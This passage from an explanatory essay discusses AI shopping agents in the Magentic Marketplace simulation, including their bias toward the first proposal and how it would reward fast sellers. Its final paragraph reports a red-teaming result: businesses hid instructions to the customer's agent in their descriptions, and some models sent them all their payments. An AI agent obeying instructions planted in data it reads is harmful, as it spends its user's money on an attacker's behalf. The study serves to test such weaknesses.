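Language models may do better at research than at trading. In one benchmark that ThinkAdvisor describes, ChatGPT, given company filings and analysts' forecasts, correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time. A firm could use such predictions offline and leave the trading to a simpler program, as the large trading firms do with their own models. A similar division may suit bargaining, since specialised programs beat language models in nearly every comparison in the negotiation tournament mentioned earlier.

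### Shopping in the Magentic Marketplace

Shopping is easier for a language model than trading, because it only has to find a good offer, not outguess a market. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulates a market in which language models act for both customers and businesses. The smaller version has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger has 100 customers and 300 businesses. The businesses are restaurants in one set of tests and building contractors in another.

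A purchase goes through these steps:

1. The customer's agent searches for businesses and sends messages to some of them.
2. Each business's agent answers questions and may send a proposal with items and prices.
3. The customer's agent accepts a proposal by paying for it.

A customer might want tacos and a drink from a restaurant with parking. If these items cost $20 on average, a complete order is worth $40 in the simulation. A restaurant that provides everything for $18 leaves the customer $22 better off. A restaurant that charges $15 but has no parking leaves the customer $15 worse off, because a partial match is worth nothing.

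When the agents received the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. As the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Bansal and colleagues suspect that part of the reason was a strong preference for the first proposal to arrive. The models chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third, which usually gave the first business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In the mildest case, GPT-4.1 hired the first contractor to make a proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5. In some cases, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first proposal.

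Bansal and colleagues describe this as an advantage of speed over quality, but the figures measure the effect of arriving first, not how much better a late proposal would have to be to win. Taking the first acceptable offer can be sensible when waiting has drawbacks. But the agents had been told to find the lowest price that met every requirement, and an agent cannot do that if it pays before seeing the other offers.

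### How a hasty buyer rewards fast sellers

Suppose three contractors each make $50 on a job, and all their customers use GPT-4.1, which showed the mildest bias in the tests. A contractor that always answers third makes an average of $6.65 per request. If it answered first, it would make $30, so it could spend up to $23.35 per request on a faster reply without earning less. Lowering its price would help much less, because most customers would have paid another contractor before seeing its offer.

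If owners expand the businesses that make money and copy their software, fast sellers will spread. The easiest way to answer sooner may be to reason less, for instance by sending a standard offer without asking what the customer needs. A seller could also prepare good offers in advance and use a quick rule to respond live, as trading firms do. If all sellers speed up, they all pay for the extra speed but none gets ahead, as in the race between exchanges.

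The buyer's habit rewards speed without any exchange having to impose a rule. In one respect, it rewards speed even more than price-time priority does, because it puts time ahead of price, so the fastest seller can also charge more.

The race is a prediction, because the sellers in the simulation did not learn or change their software. Customers might also abandon an agent that overpays, but every model tested had the bias to some degree, so switching models might not have avoided it. A shared mistake is hard to notice without a better performer to compare with, as with the trading programs that all gave up on large orders.

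The buyer's software could remove the reward for speed by collecting proposals for, say, 30 seconds and showing them to the model together, like a small batch auction. This has a reasonable chance of working, because the stronger models showed little preference for the business listed first in search results. The order of arrival seems to have mattered because the models acted before all the proposals had arrived.

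Buyers that are easily deceived would also reward dishonest sellers. Bansal and colleagues let some businesses invent awards and reviews, or hide instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. When a business hid instructions, GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent it all their payments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tricks but was among the models most likely to accept the first offer. More capable buyers may therefore stop rewarding deception but still reward speed.
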